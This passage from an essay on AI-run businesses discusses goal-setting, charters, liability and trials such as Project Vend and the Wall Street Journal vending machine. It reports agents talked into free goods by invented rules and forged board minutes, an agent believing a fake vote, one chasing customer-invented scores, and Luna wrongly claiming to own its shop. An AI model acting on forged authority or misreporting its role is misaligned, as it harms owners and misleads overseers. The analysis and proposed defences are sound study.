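| For-profit, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Equal weights, target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Equal weights, prompted | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
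| Equal weights, fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Non-profit, target | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |
| Non-profit, prompted | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Non-profit, fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning came closer to the target for all three types of firm, but 8 of the 12 weights still differed from their targets by more than chance would explain. The for-profit version would have disappointed Ana because its weights imply that, if gains simply add up, it would give up as much as 37 cents of profit to give employees another dollar.

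Prompting worked well only for the for-profit firm. For the non-profit, it reduced the misplaced weight from 0.34 without guidance to 0.30. For the firm that wanted equal weights, it increased the misplaced weight from 0.22 to 0.26.

The comparison is unfair to prompting, though, because the prompts described the firm in words, while the fine-tuning examples came from the exact target weights. Foster and Rawski also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably follow written weights much more closely. A spreadsheet could have applied the weights exactly, since every option came with figures for all four groups. Real firms don't have those figures, and a language model would be more useful for estimating them than for adding them up.

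Foster and Rawski also assume that a firm's leaders can state their priorities beforehand, and concede that their approach may be less suitable for organizations with many competing voices. But their way of measuring weights could help owners of those organizations too. Each situation they gave the model included the consequences of every option, so the model's choices couldn't reflect its own forecast. The agent could similarly ask Chloe which plan she would want if the chance of high demand were known to be exactly 0.6. If she is merely pessimistic, she would choose Expand, but if she fears for her job, she would choose Steady.

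## Fixing the goal in a charter, and trials of AI-run businesses

However the owners choose a goal, they can write it into the firm's charter, the founding document that sets out the firm's purpose and who may decide what. Because a charter is harder to change than an ordinary instruction, it protects the owners who benefit from a deal against those who want to undo it after losing influence, but it also makes any mistake in the goal harder to correct.

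### Company law without self-interested managers

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) asked what would happen to company law if software replaced the people at the top of a firm. Much of that law exists because managers pursue their own interests. They argue that software acts in neither good nor bad faith, and precisely and thoroughly pursues whatever goal it has. Agency problems would then fade, and the main question would become which goal to set.

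Existing law doesn't define a company's goal precisely enough for an algorithm to follow. German law tells the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests, but leaves it a lot of room to decide what that means. An algorithm would need to know how much the share price counts, over what period, what else counts, and what to do when two aims conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller doubt that legislators should give software the same discretion as a board. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price.

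One proposal is for the law to define a range of permitted goals, called a corridor. The founders of a firm without human directors would declare that its goal is inside the corridor, and the authorities would wind up the firm if its goal left the corridor. The registrar wouldn't judge whether the firm was socially acceptable, because such discretion could deter risky but useful investments.

A corridor protects outsiders, but it does little to settle disagreements among owners. Suppose the law required the example firm to charge at least 5 for the noise from Expand. That would rule out Ana's preferred charge of 0, but Ben's 8.6 and Chloe's 36 would both still be legal. Someone would also have to check that the agent follows the goal its founders declared. Foster and Rawski's fine-tuned models missed most of their target weights, so an agent could be given a goal inside the corridor and still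 act on one outside it.

### Paying for accidents

Software with a permitted goal can still break the law and hurt people. Armour and Eidenmüller would make the firm strictly liable, so it would pay for the damage whether or not anyone had been careless. Under the usual negligence rule, many victims would get nothing. But strict liability helps little if the firm can't pay, and a firm without human directors has no manager to hold responsible. Armour and Eidenmüller expect this problem to appear first in subsidiaries with one narrow job, such as a company that owns a single self-driving taxi and little else.

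The same problem can distort the agent's choice of plan. Suppose that, before counting accidents, Expand has a market value of 110 and Steady has 100. Expand also has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 in damage. The average damage is 20, twice Expand's advantage over Steady. But if the firm has no other assets, its owners can lose at most the firm's whole payoff. The accident risk therefore lowers Expand's value by only 2% of 110, to 107.8, and the agent still chooses it.

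Armour and Eidenmüller propose compulsory insurance as a remedy. If the firm must insure against the full 1,000 and the premium equals the average damage, Expand is worth 90 and the agent chooses Steady. Partial cover can have the same effect, but in this example the legal minimum would have to be about 400. Insurers would also charge safe firms less, which would give owners a reason to choose a cautious goal.

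As an alternative, Armour and Eidenmüller consider making shareholders pay in proportion to their shares. If the accident happened when the firm had earned 200, the owners would owe the other 800: 320 from Ana, 280 from Ben and 200 from Chloe. Chloe might well object to paying for a plan she had voted against. Armour and Eidenmüller worry that rich shareholders could use chains of foreign companies to avoid paying, so compulsory insurance looks more workable.

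They would hold the firm responsible rather than its software supplier, because the firm decides how to design and use its algorithms and so can prevent failures most cheaply. This argument was more plausible in 2020 than it is now. The café in Stockholm runs on Google's Gemini, and the people who set it up can rewrite the model's instructions but can't retrain it. If a failure came from the training, Google could probably have prevented it at lower cost.

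Any of these rules can also drive firms abroad. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for self-driving corporations by keeping their rules lax.

### Whether an AI can be a director

In 2020, according to Armour and Eidenmüller, many jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, didn't require human directors. Delaware required every board member to be a natural person, but it let a company's charter change who manages the company, and on one reading the charter could abolish the board. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and German law requires every member of a stock corporation's management board to be human.

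Laws that allow non-human directors are generally written to let one company serve as a director of another. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a director, but a company serving as one could follow all of the agent's recommendations. In 2014, a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, though legally Vital was only an observer.

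People or companies have so far been accountable for what the agents in AI-run businesses do. Andon Labs, for example, is the legal employer of the people who work in its shops, according to Fortune (2026), though its co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the shops as having no human decision-makers.

Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law for organizations that run on blockchain programs. It let such an organization register as "algorithmically managed", but only if people could update the programs, which rules out a goal that nobody can ever change.

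### Situations the charter doesn't mention

Such a condition makes sense because the goal of an AI system is like a contract, a comparison that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield make in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Contracts are nearly always incomplete, because people can't foresee every situation, and some of what they care about is too hard to describe or to prove in court.

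Their example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. There is a vase in its path, and the reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around it. The worker knows what an employer would want and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract. A robot that has only the reward lacks this background, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to draw on it.

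Today's language models have absorbed a great deal of common sense and would usually spare the vase. But common sense can't settle a disagreement among the owners about what the charter should have said. Somebody then needs the right to decide, which economists call a residual right of control. In work from the 1980s, Grossman and Hart treat this right as the essence of ownership.

Suppose the example firm's charter fixes the charge for noise at 12, so the agent chooses Steady. A year later the neighbours move out and a warehouse replaces their homes. The agent keeps giving up 10 to prevent noise that nobody would hear. All three owners want to remove the charge. Suppose instead that a school opens next door. Chloe wants a higher charge, Ana wants none, and the charter doesn't mention schools.

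A high voting threshold works well for the warehouse. Any two of the owners have between 60% and 75% of the votes, so if a change to the goal needs 80%, all three must agree to it. They can fix a mistake they all regret, and no two of them can rewrite the goal against the third's interests. However, Ana gains 4 from removing the charge, so Chloe might refuse to sign until Ana pays her.

The 80% rule keeps the school's charge at 12, whether or not that still makes sense. A simple majority could change it, but could also reverse itself at the next meeting, since repeated votes on more than one issue can cycle through the same options without settling. The owners could set different thresholds for different changes, or let an outsider decide when they can't agree. The outsider would also need a goal, although a person can do the job without a complete one.

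### Anthropic's division of control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public on October 26, 2026, with a structure that splits control several ways. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders get a share of the profits but almost no control. People run Anthropic, but an AI-run firm could divide control similarly.

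A single holder with 50.1% of the votes wins every time, so outside shareholders can't produce a cycle of majorities. The founders have to settle any disagreements among themselves inside their company.

The structure also separates votes from money. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing any of the joint vote. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, holding less equity with the same vote makes an owner who cares about outsiders more willing to prevent harm, since she bears less of the cost. She also has less reason to worry about what her decisions cost the other shareholders, who can't outvote her.

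The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so the amendment terms matter as much as the power itself.

### Shops that AI agents ran

Anthropic, with Andon Labs, has also tried putting an AI agent in charge of a business. In Project Vend, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius was the owner of a vending machine and its task was to generate profits.

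The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack. They had no authority over its goal, but they talked it into discounts and free goods. One offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Another pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money.

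In the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared after a switch to newer models and better tools, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour.

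These results count against Armour and Eidenmüller's picture of software that pursues its goal precisely and thoroughly. Anthropic's explanation is that training to be helpful made the models decide like a friend who wants to be nice. Claudius wasn't enriching itself, as a disloyal manager might, but the owner of such a shop still bears a residual loss, as with Foster and Rawski's models.

Andon Labs' own businesses have done no better. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. In April 2026, the company opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.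 Five months later, $60,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

The café in Stockholm was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

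Accounts differ on who was in charge of Andon Market. Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna said it made most decisions without human approval and asked "the Board" when it got stuck. SFGate's reporter thought that humans still had to approve every decision. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. Luna's claim to own the shop is wrong, since Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, but Claudius's instructions had also called Claudius the owner. An agent that believes it owns the business has no clear idea whose instructions can change its goal.

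### Votes and board decisions that never happened

During the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius that their whole part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

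In a more elaborate case, the Wall Street Journal hosted a Claudius machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. The reporter Joanna Stern ran the trial and described it in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius again had instructions to generate profits, and nearly 70 journalists could message it. One made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which Stern later returned. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

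Anthropic replaced this version with one that used a newer model and had Seymour as its supervisor. For a while it refused to lower prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long sent Claudius a document that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. The business's stated mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also sent forged board minutes that named people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

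Long had forged a charter as well as a vote. A fixed goal would have been no defence, because she convinced the agents that the people entitled to change it had already done so. The second agent, Seymour, didn't help much either. Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

Some goals changed without a forged document. In an example from Andon Labs' 2025 safety report, a customer asked an agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritize raising those scores far above making a profit.

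### Checking who speaks for the owners

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newspaper's machine may have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, filled up. As the window fills, the original instructions can have less effect on what the model does. Similar lapses have continued in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave the Associated Press, Landymore's source, much the same context-window explanation for the café's repeated orders.

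Owners can reduce this risk by keeping the charter outside the agent's memory. An ordinary program could store the goal, show it to the agent before each large decision, and accept a change only after checking the owners' digital signatures against the share register. The agent could not edit the goal. Such a program would have rejected Long's minutes, however official they looked. Fixed limits also help. If the checkout had blocked any price below cost, the journalist's demand that Claudius stop charging would have done little damage.

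The forgeries worked on models from 2025, and current models may be harder to fool. The trials also can't show how an agent would cope with a real dispute between owners, because none of these businesses had owners who were really in dispute. The employees and journalists were mostly playing. When Claudius announced the wrong chief executive, Anthropic could overrule it because nobody seriously doubted that Anthropic was in charge. Better evidence may come from Pion, a system Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that lets other people hand their businesses over to AI agents, since some of those businesses may have several owners.

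Signatures won't settle every dispute between the owners. Suppose Ben and Chloe, who together hold 60% of the votes, sign an instruction to cancel Expand. They say this is a change of plan, which needs a simple majority. Ana says it is a change of goal, which needs 80%. The signatures are genuine, but the owners disagree about what the charter means. They could name an arbitrator in advance, but the agent also needs to know whether to continue Expand while the arbitrator decides, because continuing gives Ana what she wants in the meantime and stopping gives Ben and Chloe what they want.
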